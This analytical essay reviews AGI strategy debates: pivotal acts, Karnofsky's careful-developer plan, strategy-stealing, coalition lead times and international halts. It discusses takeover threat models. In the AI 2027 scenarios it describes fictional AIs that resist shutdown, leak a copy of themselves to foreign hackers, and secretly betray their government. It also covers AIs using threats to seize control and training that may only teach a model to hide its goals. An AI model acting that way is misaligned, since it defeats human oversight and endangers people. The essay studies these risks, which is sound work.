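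Stopping other AGI projects would take a powerful AI, and that AI would have to be aligned. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could avoid this requirement by building an AI that is good at stopping AGI projects and useless for anything else, because methods that solve the problems people want solved also tend to solve problems they would rather the AI left alone. Developers can train a system a million times under safe conditions, but its good behaviour would then have to carry over to a single real attempt, in a complicated world where people are fighting back.

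Yudkowsky said he would accept a system that could perform the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought the techniques of 2022 could not achieve even that.

The premise about weak acts is the easiest to doubt. Part of the evidence for it is that people had looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. But Bensinger, who shares most of Yudkowsky's outlook, wrote in the discussion of Critch's essay that there had been little serious analysis or debate about the options. If so, the failure to find one is weak evidence for the premise.

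### A condition on capability

The argument compares three levels of capability. Let *P* be the most capable system that is passively safe, *A* the most capable system that the coalition can align, and *T* the least capable system that could do the job of stopping outsiders. The coalition can safely use its AI for that job only if *A* is at least as great as *T*. (Any system at or below *P* counts as aligned here, because people would survive its mistakes.)

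| How hard the task is | What the coalition can do |
|---|---|
| *T* is at or below *P* | Stop outsiders with a weak system that could do little harm |
| *T* is above *P* but not above *A* | Stop outsiders with a system that would be lethal if the alignment work were faulty |
| *T* is above *A* | Leave outsiders free, or use a system that it cannot align |

Yudkowsky's premise about weak acts rules out the first row, and his pessimism about alignment puts the world in the third. In that row, the coalition has to choose between the outsider failure and a serious risk of the alignment failure. It might have an aligned assistant that does excellent science and earns a lot of money, and still be unable to stop anyone from building unaligned AGI. The coalition may have solved alignment only for systems up to a certain strength, and whether that is sufficient depends on how strong a system the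 task requires.

The levels also change over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that *A* is 40 and rises by 10 a year, while *T* is 60 and rises by 5 a year as outsiders multiply and improve their defences. The coalition will meet the condition after four years. If an outsider can build an unaligned AGI within three years, the coalition fails even though its alignment research is advancing twice as fast as the task is getting harder. Capability is not a single number, but the example shows that a coalition could improve its position by raising *A*, lowering *T* or delaying the outsiders.

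Politics can lower *T*. A commenter on Critch's earlier essay, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), described a trade-off between technical and political ability. A person who could build a limitless aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler with limitless political power would need no advanced AI. Any realistic plan needs some of each, and a coalition with less of one will need more of the other. If every government agreed to a halt and enforced it, inspectors and police could prevent unaligned AGI without the help of an aligned AI.

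Tyre acknowledges that his reasoning assumes humanity can't do this, since otherwise it should simply ban AGI. The claim that no weak act exists is therefore partly a claim about politics. It could be true for a lone company facing hostile rivals but false for an alliance of most governments. MIRI now proposes a halt in an attempt to change this political assumption.

Weaker systems might also help without force. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers AI that only makes predictions, such as what future research would contain. Developers might use it to speed up safety research, or to compare many arguments and find the ones most likely to persuade other people to slow down, postpone a release or join a single organisation. The paper counts these uses as possible pivotal acts, and adds that users should make sure claims are true before using a model to spread them.

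Yudkowsky replies to such proposals that better public arguments would be welcome but would not stop a developer who ignores them. This is a good reply if every developer has to be persuaded, but less good if it is sufficient to persuade enough governments, which could then restrain the remaining developers by ordinary means.

AGI may also be easier to align for some pivotal acts than for others. Bensinger suggests using AGI to build detailed, fast-running emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best human thinkers could then track AGI projects and intervene in a more targeted way, without mass destruction of property. This might lower *T*, but it wouldn't be a weak act, since nobody today knows how to build such emulations.

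### Herd's version, in which alignment is solved

Yudkowsky expects the coalition to fall short because it cannot align a strong enough system. Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes a scenario in which alignment works, but the number of AGIs that obey their owners grows until one owner strikes first. Herd expects projects to build obedient AGIs partly because the people who run them like power and partly because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values. An obedient system also lets its developers correct their mistakes.

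Herd also assumes that AI improves gradually, which makes alignment easier but makes stopping outsiders harder. Because the first AGI would not be overwhelmingly powerful, its owner would have to sabotage existing projects by fairly conventional means and then keep up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Herd suspects that the head of a company would not dare to try. A government would be more likely to try, but the risk of war would then be greater.

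Herd compares the owners of the multiplying AGIs, if nobody acts, to players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did. Players who meet repeatedly can punish a betrayal in the next round, but the AGI owners can't, because the first attack would probably decide the outcome. An owner could also prepare in secret, and the number of owners keeps growing.

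Herd's fear of escalation has some support. Some writers think a state that alone held powerful AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to get its preferred outcome in every sphere of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper points out that other governments might fear for their countries' survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that states have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain such an advantage. It gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI, but argues that they might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

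The missile crisis shows that leaders will risk war, but it ended without one, so it does not show that such risks will end in war. The argument also applies to a coalition that never intends to attack, because rivals who fear its AI may act before it decides what to do.

Companies and governments may hesitate to stop rival projects. A commenter on Herd's essay noted that a pivotal act would mean illegally breaking into other countries' computers and damaging property, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had given no sign of planning one. Governments might carry one out in the name of blocking an adversary, but the United States did not block the Soviet atomic bomb project, although doing so might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly. The commenter thought it unreasonable to be more than about 80% confident that the American government would stop every adversary's project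 in time.

Herd changed his mind about the hesitation within two days of posting. After reading the comments, he thought the danger of letting AGI spread was so obvious that the first groups to control an AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGIs capable of rapid self-improvement spread. He hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AGI broadly so that other governments would agree to it, and enforce it using as little force as possible.

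Herd's original argument relied on the first groups being too timid to prevent disaster, and this edit removes that step. If they do act, the outcome depends on whether they succeed and on what they do with their power afterwards. Herd's hope depends on leaders seeing the danger clearly once they have talked to a superhuman AGI, and he asked readers to help him judge how likely that is. Later, in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he drafted a comment to the White House because he believed governments would recognise AGI's importance for national security. He thought that if they did so soon enough, the United States might work with China to slow AGI's spread.

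### Who would strike first

A commenter on Herd's essay argued that the original version contradicted itself by claiming both that a pivotal act is too difficult and that the first AGI owner to attack would win. To win, the attacker would have to keep new rivals from appearing, which is itself a pivotal act. If that is too hard, someone with a new AGI would soon displace the attacker.

Herd agreed that the same capabilities would allow both, but replied that a successful act could still be difficult and bloody. In Herd's view, the worst owners would tend to act first, because people with selfish plans for the future would find it much easier to order such an act than decent people, who would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

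This reply answers the charge of contradiction, because the capability needed depends on how much harm the attacker will accept. Stopping every rival is harder if few people may die, so *T* is lower for a ruthless owner. There may be a period in which that owner could win but a scrupulous coalition could not yet act in a way its members would accept. During that period, the coalition's scruples would put it at a military disadvantage. It can avoid this if its lead is long enough to reach its own, higher threshold before anyone ruthless has an AGI.

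Herd also considers cases in which nobody strikes. Nuclear-armed states have avoided destroying each other so far, though there are only nine of them. A few AGI owners with similar values could together prevent others from getting AGI. Another commenter suggests that if AGI makes the economy grow very fast, an agreement to share the gains fairly would reduce the temptation to attack. Herd thinks this might stabilise relations among a few owners but would fail if AGI kept spreading, because teenagers and other people with irrational urges to strike first would eventually get it.

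A commenter also worried about what would follow a successful pivotal act, because an AI powerful enough to perform one could probably also enforce one country's or company's rule over everyone else, perhaps permanently. Outsiders who understand this have a reason to resist the coalition even if they believe all its claims about alignment.

### Tyre's conditions

Whether anyone needs to strike first depends on how AGIs would fight. Tyre argues that a pre-emptive pivotal act is necessary if some method of conflict favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and people can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

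The offence-defence balance matters because a coalition that can defend itself does not have to prevent an attacker from being built. A separate question is how much advantage greater intelligence gives. Tyre imagines two AIs, one 50% more intelligent than the other, each controlling a fleet of drones. The less intelligent AI would need extra drones to make up for its inferior tactics. If it needs only a few, a large number of aligned AIs and humans could contain a somewhat cleverer enemy through greater resources. If no realistic number is enough, even a small lead in intelligence could be decisive.

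How hard a technology is to build affects whether the world can enforce a ban on it. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, since a country can do little about a launch except threaten to retaliate. But they require scarce uranium and a long, expensive development process, which is why only about nine states have them. Tyre thinks the world would have very little hope of preventing a nuclear explosion if anyone could set one off with household materials.

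If no method of conflict has both properties, Tyre accepts that a large number of relatively aligned AIs could defeat even the most powerful system, as long as that system was not too far ahead and the others did not collude with it. Proposals to contain rivals by wide defence are based on this possibility.

Tyre expects the properties to hold, because an attacker can choose any method while a defender has to guard against all of them. The balance between attack and defence also changes with technology. Mounted knights beat the phalanx once they had stirrups, and longbows and firearms later beat the knights. If each generation of AGI invents new weapons within months, an advantage for defence may not last long.

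One of Tyre's readers objected that few weapons in history have strongly favoured the attacker. By Tyre's reasoning, Russia should easily have crushed Ukraine, because it could choose among many kinds of attack. German submarines had a great advantage over Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but Germany still lost.

Tyre was unsure what to make of this. He suggested that Russia's nuclear weapons would allow total destruction, but that most aggressors hold back from it because they want to capture something. He also thought history may be misleading, because people remember the wars in which neither side had an overwhelming advantage, while very one-sided wars end quickly or never begin.

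These replies are reasonable, but the submarine example still weakens his argument. The argument requires that winning the kind of fighting where the attacker has an advantage also wins the whole conflict, or at least gives the attacker the means to win it. Tyre can point to nuclear weapons as one technology that comes close. AGI might produce another, and a cheap one, but that depends on weapons nobody has invented.

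Even a strong defence might only slow an unaligned AGI down. Tyre describes a system that cannot win a sudden conflict but is better than its rivals at business and research. Over months or years, it could gather enough resources to overpower them. A coalition would at least have more time to notice and respond than it would in a surprise attack.

### Critch's objection to planning for force

Suppose the coalition met all these conditions and had an AGI that could shut down every other project. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch argues that even planning to use it this way would make the world less safe. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system, but he disagrees that the first group to build a safe AGI should shut the others down by force. By force, he means violating other people's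 property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to.

His first concern is the kind of organisation this would create. It would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the organisation grew, its members would come to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. Once they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. In his later essay, Critch adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear employees with so little respect for boundaries, since one of them might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

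His second concern is that the plan would provoke rivals, who would learn of it because staff move between companies. They would fear for their control over the future and even for their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The coalition would then have less time to raise *A*, and *T* would rise because its opponents would be better prepared.

A formal model supports part of this. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer decides whether to deploy AGI before a rival does. AGI is worth *V* if it works and costs *I* to build, and an unaligned one causes damage *D*. The developer believes that its own AGI has a chance *π*<sub>self</sub> of being aligned and that the rival's has a chance *π*<sub>rival</sub>. In a race where the winner takes everything, it prefers to go first if *V* is greater than

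(*I* − *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)) / *π*<sub>self</sub>.

The paper calls *D*(*π*<sub>self</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>) the saviour premium, the extra value the developer sees in going first because it believes it is safer than its rival. Suppose *I* is 10 and the developer gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being aligned. If it thinks the rival is equally safe, it wants to go first only if AGI is worth more than 12.5. If it gives the rival 70%, that threshold falls to 6.25 when *D* is 50 and to zero when *D* is 100, so in the second case it would go first even if AGI brought it almost no benefit.

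Fearing a larger catastrophe makes a developer more likely to hurry if it feels even slightly superior to its rival, and both sides can feel superior at once. The model covers the decision to deploy but not the decision to attack, so it does not test Critch's whole argument. But if each side also expected a winning rival to shut it down by force, coming second would look even worse.

In the rest of his case, Critch predicts how people would behave. These predictions are plausible, but he could not point to an AGI company that had adopted such a plan and suffered for it. He was relieved that, as far as he could tell, the successful companies had not adopted one.

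Critch agrees that humanity should have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely, but he objects to AGI developers planning and building them. Before companies reach AGI, he says, they will develop other surprising capabilities, which they can demonstrate to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people can then help to regulate the technology.

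A commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". People who talk about pivotal acts usually know that the United Nations would be a better enforcer than a private company, but they do not expect to persuade it. In the commenter's view, they may be too pessimistic about institutions, but they are not making a logical error. This seems right. If people outside the industry can be convinced in time, Critch's route is better on almost every count. If they can't, his warnings about mistrust still apply, but they don't provide another way to stop the next AGI.

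### One act or many

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists. He takes this as a reason for no single organisation to attempt one. He argues that the world still needs a "pivotal outcome", a large change that makes it safer, but that many organisations could each contribute part of it.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices disables equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one company imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices within their own borders, it would be a pivotal process. He thinks a process would be safer because it changes the world a piece at a time and causes less alarm. He admits that it involves very difficult coordination problems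 and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about destroying GPUs to be frank about how alarming any such plan would be.

Other commenters raised technical objections. One argued that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and frequently updated, and that a superhuman AI could probably hack it. Another replied that engineers can make simple, fixed-purpose systems that are effectively impossible to hack, but could not say what a rogue AI detector would look for. The same commenter asked what the system would do if it were in the United States and the suspected AI were in China or Russia.

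Yudkowsky's questions show that Critch has not removed coercion from the plan. If most countries take part and one refuses, somebody must still decide whether to force it. But a process could leave far fewer countries to force, and people may accept a rule from their own government that they would resist if a foreign company imposed it. A process lowers *T* in the capability condition by turning outsiders into participants, but this takes time.

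Bensinger's reply to Critch is mostly about time. A plan can be unlikely to cause a disaster itself but still leave one likely to happen. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration banned some tests for the virus. This prevented any harm from faulty tests, but Bensinger thinks the lack of testing did much more harm. He expects that once some group can build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process comes first. He also expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so extra steps at that stage could keep a careful project from doing harm but make it too late to prevent a disaster.

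He does not object to looking for pivotal processes, but he thinks treating pivotal acts as villainous would leave people unprepared if one turned out to be necessary. Critch would answer that open preparation frightens rivals. Both could be right, and a coalition would then have to choose between being unprepared and provoking the race it wants to prevent.

Another participant gave pivotal acts of the usual kind only about a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same odds. The participant attributed the disagreement mainly to whether people expect gradual change, which means many small measures can add up, or sudden jumps that leave no time for them. Bensinger rejected that description of his views, saying he had no general belief in sudden change but expected a jump in this case because AGI would be a powerful new invention, different in kind from the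 AI of 2022.

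## The case for a coalition that stays ahead

A careful coalition might prevent disaster without shutting down other projects. If its safe systems are more capable than everyone else's, and people already use them to fix security holes and watch for trouble, an outsider's unaligned AGI may never get a chance to take over. Most of the coalition's work would then look like ordinary business and diplomacy.

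Karnofsky describes how this could happen in three phases. He returns to Magma, his imagined careful company, and adds an international agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. The agency could be a private non-profit or a body that governments create by treaty. Its main strength would be its reputation, because governments would usually follow advice from the best experts available. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency both act well and trust each other, which he admits is rosy.

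### Karnofsky's three phases

The first phase lasts until Magma has a system that is both very powerful and reliably aligned. Magma works mostly on alignment, but it also has to prevent theft of its models, because a less careful group could use a stolen one with little further effort. It looks for deals with rivals, from sharing information to a full merger. Rivals that own shares in Magma would have less reason to race against it. Karnofsky expects these deals to become easier once one company is clearly in front, since companies now disagree about which of them will matter most.

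Meanwhile, the agency monitors every major project and presses careless ones to improve. It can endorse careful developers, which would help them hire and perhaps obtain computing power. With enough legal authority, it could also penalise careless developers or shut them down.

Both have to be selective about what they publish. Magma should disclose the security holes it finds to everyone but keep secret how to copy its best model. Much of its research will fall in between, because a method that makes AI safer may also make it more capable. Karnofsky would sometimes share such research only with cautious developers, but he leaves open how to decide who is cautious.

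In the second phase, Magma has its powerful aligned system, but careless projects are still running. Magma uses the system for security, monitoring and alignment research, and it can share the results for free. The agency could then require any system above a certain capability to do as well in alignment tests as one built with Magma's methods. It might even reserve Magma's most useful products for countries that admit inspectors.

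Karnofsky hopes that Magma's advantage will sustain itself. People would adopt its systems widely because they trust them, which would bring in money and computing power, and the systems would help Magma build and align their successors. An unaligned AI would have to compete with all of these systems for money and allies.

The third phase begins when the risk of anyone deploying unaligned AI is very low. People could still use aligned AI to seize power, and Karnofsky expects some would try.

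Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives more specific advice to a developer, also called Magma. Until AI makes Magma's software research roughly three times faster, Magma should increase its AI's capabilities aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation. That includes raising awareness of the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and preparing extreme security. The advice makes sense for a company that must stay ahead to be useful, but to outsiders such a company looks just like a reckless one, and its rivals may speed up in response.

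A leading company might also influence others by example. If it showed by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, regulators and rival engineers would find the danger harder to dismiss. If it then sold an aligned system at a competitive price, other companies could no longer claim that safety was impractical. Customers would have a selfish reason to prefer that system, since a misaligned one might work against them.

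A careful company at the frontier could share its alignment method with competitors, which is a good argument for having at least one there. But sharing the method may mean giving away valuable trade secrets, and very few people might be able to check that it works. The second problem may be manageable, since most people already rely on a few experts to judge whether a medicine is safe. Even so, a developer that thinks the risk from unaligned AGI is negligible could ignore the experts.

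### Karnofsky's last resorts

Karnofsky gives several reasons why the plan might fail. Alignment methods that work at first may stop working on more capable systems, so that safe systems fall behind. Careless developers may invest more than careful ones. Offence may also have such an advantage over defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources.

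If peaceful measures look insufficient, he would have the agency ask governments to suppress dangerous AI development. He compares this to their past action against nuclear and chemical weapons and against chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Governments could threaten military intervention or carry out cyberattacks, and Magma's AI might supply better surveillance or weapons. He warns that a clumsy approach could lead a government to deploy its own most advanced AI before its rivals do.

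If others were about to deploy something worse, he would, as a last resort, deploy a system that has a real chance of being misaligned. He would set a high bar for this, because developers tend to trust their own systems too much.

Karnofsky's plan therefore avoids force only if the peaceful measures work. That depends mainly on how much protection a majority of safe systems provides and how long the coalition has to build that majority.

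### Keeping most of the influence

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states a condition under which a majority would be enough. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans must have an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. "Stealing" means copying. With aligned AI's help, people could invest, build and bargain as well as an unaligned AI could.

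Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the rest. We can think of those people as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If every group can copy the AI's strategy, by symmetry each of the hundred parties should expect to end up with 1% of the influence. The unaligned AI would remain a minor power, and the coalition would not have to destroy it or stop its makers.

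The result changes quickly if the unaligned AI uses resources more effectively than people do. Suppose it has a share *s* of resources and uses them *k* times as effectively. If influence is proportional to resources multiplied by effectiveness, its share of influence is *ks*/(*ks* + 1 − *s*). With 1% of the resources, it gets about 9% of the influence if *k* is 10, and about half if *k* is 100.

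An unaligned AI is more dangerous if its advantage keeps growing than if it gains an advantage only once. Suppose it starts with 1% of all resources. If its resources double once relative to everyone else's, its share rises to about 2%. If they double every year, it has more than everyone else combined in under seven years.

Christiano accepts that an unaligned AI might care more about the distant future than people do and so devote more of its resources to it, but he argues that this gives the AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, a researcher, replied in the comments that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

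Wei Dai's main objection is that an AI that respects its users' wishes also has to respect their mistakes. Users may reject a good plan because they don't understand it, while an unaligned AI does not need anyone's approval. Christiano answered that users need not direct every step. They can ask their AI to acquire "flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and let it judge which resources will be useful.

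Wei Dai found this much broader than the narrow preferences in Christiano's earlier writing, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano replied that he had always meant what people would prefer on reflection. That may clear him of inconsistency, but a coalition would still depend more on its AI being aligned as it gave the AI more freedom to compete.

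Some people may also make no effort to keep their influence, and Christiano worries that they will hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal to work towards rather than an assumption. If the goal is too hard, he wrote, it would make more sense to seek a large enough advantage to prevent unaligned AI, or to coordinate the world's governments to prevent it.

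### Which side has the advantage in a fight

The symmetry argument also fails if a small party can destroy much more than it can build. An unaligned AI could threaten people with a plague, and because people care intensely about their own lives and their families, a few successful threats might be enough for it to gain control without killing everyone. People could not copy this strategy, because the AI does not share their weaknesses, such as vulnerability to disease.

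How serious this is depends on the kind of attack. The table sets out what might help each side.

| Kind of attack | What helps the attacker | What helps the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | One pathogen can spread by itself | Screening of DNA orders, early detection, fast vaccine production |
| Cyber | One unpatched hole may be enough | Owners can search their own code first and share repairs |
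| Persuasion | A lie can be tailored to one important person | Proof of where messages come from, AI advisers that spot manipulation |
| Physical | Power grids and data centres are hard to guard everywhere | Governments already have armies and factories |
| Economic | Theft and fraud are open to it | Aligned AI can take most of the legal business |

Biology probably favours the attacker most, because a pathogen copies itself while people have to manufacture and distribute every dose of a vaccine. Better AI could design a vaccine in a day without making the factories much faster. Cybersecurity is less clear, because the same AI that finds a security flaw can help fix it. If defenders get the best system first, they could fix many flaws before an attacker with similar abilities appears, as long as people install the fixes.

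Aligned systems' control of most of the economy may also protect people less than it seems to. Aligned systems can dominate legal markets, but an unaligned AI could still steal money or hire people under false identities, and it may not need much money to do great damage.

A coalition can make up for weak defences by layering several of them. Suppose three independent defences each stop 80% of attacks. An attack that has to get past all three succeeds 0.8% of the time, so there is about an 8% chance that at least one of ten such attacks succeeds. If the attacker finds a route guarded by only one of the defences, each attack succeeds 20% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds rises to 89%. The coalition therefore has to protect every route that could by itself lead to disaster; even very strong cybersecurity would not be enough if an attacker could use a pathogen instead.

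The defenders also have to obey the law, which an unaligned AI can ignore. A private company's AI can guard its customers' computers but usually can't legally enter someone else's to remove a threat. Police AI would have to stop at the border, and a military AI that crossed it might start a war. But lawful defenders can work openly with governments, banks and the public.

A harder case is a developer that does not believe its AI is dangerous. If the developer refuses to switch the AI off, and the AI has broken no law, the coalition may have no right to intervene. Governments could pass laws that allow intervention, but those laws would give the coalition's own AI dangerous powers.

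Many aligned systems would have a good chance of containing one unaligned AGI if it started late with few resources, if defenders had already dealt with the easiest routes to mass killing, and if none of the supposedly aligned systems took its side. An early attack might be easier to survive. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may attack while its chances are still poor, and a failed attack would warn everyone else. A more patient AI could first spend years making itself useful to companies and armies.

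Nobody has tested these conditions against a real AGI. To stay ahead, the coalition would need enough time to reach the worst weaknesses first, but defence would not have to be easier than attack in general.

### How long the lead has to be

The coalition's lead must be longer than the extra time it spends on alignment plus the time it needs to deploy protection against unaligned AGI.

If a coalition has a four-month lead and spends six weeks of it on alignment, it has about eleven weeks left to patch software, warn governments and build whatever else people need to survive an outsider's AGI. If this protection takes three months, the coalition will finish about two weeks too late, even if its alignment work succeeds.

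AI can speed up some of this work. If it triples the pace of alignment research, eighteen weeks of research takes six. Deployment is unlikely to speed up as much, because hospitals have to install software, legislatures have to pass laws and factories have to make equipment. A coalition with very fast AI researchers could therefore spend most of its lead waiting for deployment. It can shorten *D* by getting permissions and building factories before it has an aligned AGI.

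The coalition also won't know exactly how long its lead is. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be two months or six. The average lead is four months, but a plan that takes three would fail half the time. A theft could end the lead at once, so an hour spent on security may be worth more than an hour spent on research.

### Whom to admit

A coalition can lengthen its lead by admitting its closest rivals, since the nearest remaining outsider is then further behind. But each new member might leave or have its models stolen.

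Suppose a leading developer has rivals that are one, three, six and twelve months behind. Coalition members share their models, so any member that leaves takes the leader's best system with it. Each member other than the leader has an independent 10% chance of leaving before protection is ready.

| Members | Lead if everyone stays | Chance that everyone stays |
|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 1 month | 100% |
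| Leader and nearest rival | 3 months | 90% |
| Leader and two nearest rivals | 6 months | 81% |
| Leader and three nearest rivals | 12 months | 73% |

If the coalition needs five months, it should admit only two rivals. A third would add time it doesn't need and lower its chance of success from 81% to 73%. If it needs eight months, it has to admit the third and accept the greater risk of betrayal.

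Members could reduce that risk by sharing less. If a developer was six months behind and had never received the leader's model, its leaving would do little harm to a five-month plan. But access to shared research is one of the main reasons to join, so a coalition that shares very little may have trouble attracting members.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a government uses compulsion to increase the lead. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind, including China's leading company at about six months. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

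In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and shuts it down. The American government gives OpenBrain much of its domestic rivals' computing power, which helps it stay ahead while it trains safer models. China's leading AI is misaligned too. In a secret deal with OpenBrain's aligned AI, it agrees to betray the Chinese government in return for a small share of the resources in space. The two governments announce a peace treaty, but in practice the treaty puts AI loyal to the American side in charge of enforcement.

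The rivalry therefore ends through deception rather than war, and it leaves very few people in control. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox describe the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario written with help from the same team, changes two main assumptions. Two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. If the three companies had joined forces at the start, they would have led China by more than six months. OpenBrain alone has a one-month lead, shorter than the six-week delay in the example above.

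In this version, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The American government orders OpenBrain to shut down the original. By then, China's leading company has learned enough from the stolen copy to pull ahead, about a month after the theft. The two trailing American companies have merged, but too late to protect the American lead.

Both stories are fiction, so they can't show which outcome is more likely. The hopeful ending depends heavily on an unaligned system letting its developer switch it off. The second story also shows that a coalition's own AI could be the member that defects.

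*AI 2027* was a prediction. Its team later published a plan it would recommend, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that this plan calls for a verified slowdown between the United States and China rather than a race to stay ahead. Development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### A coalition of democracies

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a strategy that some people call the entente, in which a coalition of democracies would leave China out, at least at first. The democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing their supply chains, expanding quickly and limiting their adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the technology's benefits to any country that supported them. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving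 up the competition. A writer in Daily Maverick (2024) found the idea of using AI to make the West stronger and scarier than its enemies "almost convincing".

The offer of benefits is the best part of the proposal, because a government that would not stop its AGI project for safety might stop it in exchange for cheap medicines and economic growth. If enough countries agreed, the coalition would have fewer outsiders to watch.

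The lead is more of a problem. A coalition that excludes China can be ahead by at most its lead over China's best developer, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months. Limits on chips might increase that lead, but China would also take them as a sign that the coalition means to win. Under Amodei's plan, the coalition uses no force if adversaries accept the bargain, but it seeks military superiority partly to make them accept it.

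Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) objects that winning the race to AGI would be useless. Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He argues that if the democracies race, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one builds AGI.

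In Karnofsky's terms, the entente's lead would run out while it was still in the first phase. Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a real plan for controlling AGI. He also dismissed the idea that companies might keep such plans secret for commercial reasons, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner to control its AI.

One of Amodei's readers thought the real disagreement was about which disaster is more likely. The reader guessed that Amodei sees a 50–75% chance of permanent authoritarian rule if nobody acts to prevent it, well above his 5–25% chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably accept some risk of losing control of AI to keep a dictatorship from winning. But racing might raise the risk of catastrophe above 25%, and an uncontrolled AI would not leave the democracies in charge.

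Tegmark would rather have countries make full use of "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines, and would allow AGI only once its developers could give quantitative guarantees. He expects the United States and China to do this out of self-interest and then press weaker countries to follow.

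So his plan would also need a coalition able to restrain outsiders, and that coalition would not have an AGI to help it. Its advantage is that it would include the two countries most likely to race each other.

### Whether a member would know that its AI is aligned

Tegmark wrote in 2024 that many AI systems had already proved deceptive, but a reader who went through the examples thought only two were relevant. He also made an argument that doesn't depend on those examples: most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, and this might only teach a model to hide its goals.

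In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain writes down the rules its model should follow and trains the model on them, but it can't check whether the training worked. Its researchers don't know whether the model is committed to honesty or is honest only where a test could catch it lying. To find out, they would have to understand the model's internal workings better than their methods allow.

A coalition in OpenBrain's position could waste part of its lead by failing to recognize that its AI is aligned. Mistaking an unaligned AI for an aligned one would be much worse, because in Karnofsky's second phase the coalition would spread its AI through the world's computers to defend them.

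Karnofsky sees testing as one of the most important parts of development and one of the easiest to get wrong. He thinks the outlook is much better if Magma's systems pass the main safety tests on the first attempt. If they fail, the time Magma spends retraining and retesting them counts towards *A* in the lead budget, and a coalition with a lead of only a few months may be tempted to accept a doubtful result.

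## The case for governments stopping rivals by treaty or by threat

A coalition in a hurry may accept a doubtful safety test. Governments could relieve that pressure by stopping AGI projects everywhere, including their own, without waiting for an aligned AI. They already have laws, inspectors, spies and armies, and the largest AI projects depend on expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

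Governments could stop rival AI projects by treaty, with the United States and China leading a worldwide halt. They could also do it by threat, with each power warning that it will sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate it.

### Who would join the halt, and who would run it

Scher and colleagues have drafted a fifteen-article treaty. They want every country to join eventually, but only the United States and China have to join at the start. They expect those two to persuade nearly every other country to join by offering security and access to AI hardware, and to use sanctions where offers fail.

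An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

Other members would have little formal power. They could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and any amendment the Council agreed on would bind everyone immediately. The team defends this by arguing that a small council can adapt quickly and reflects who leads in AI. They leave other powerful states to negotiate for seats.

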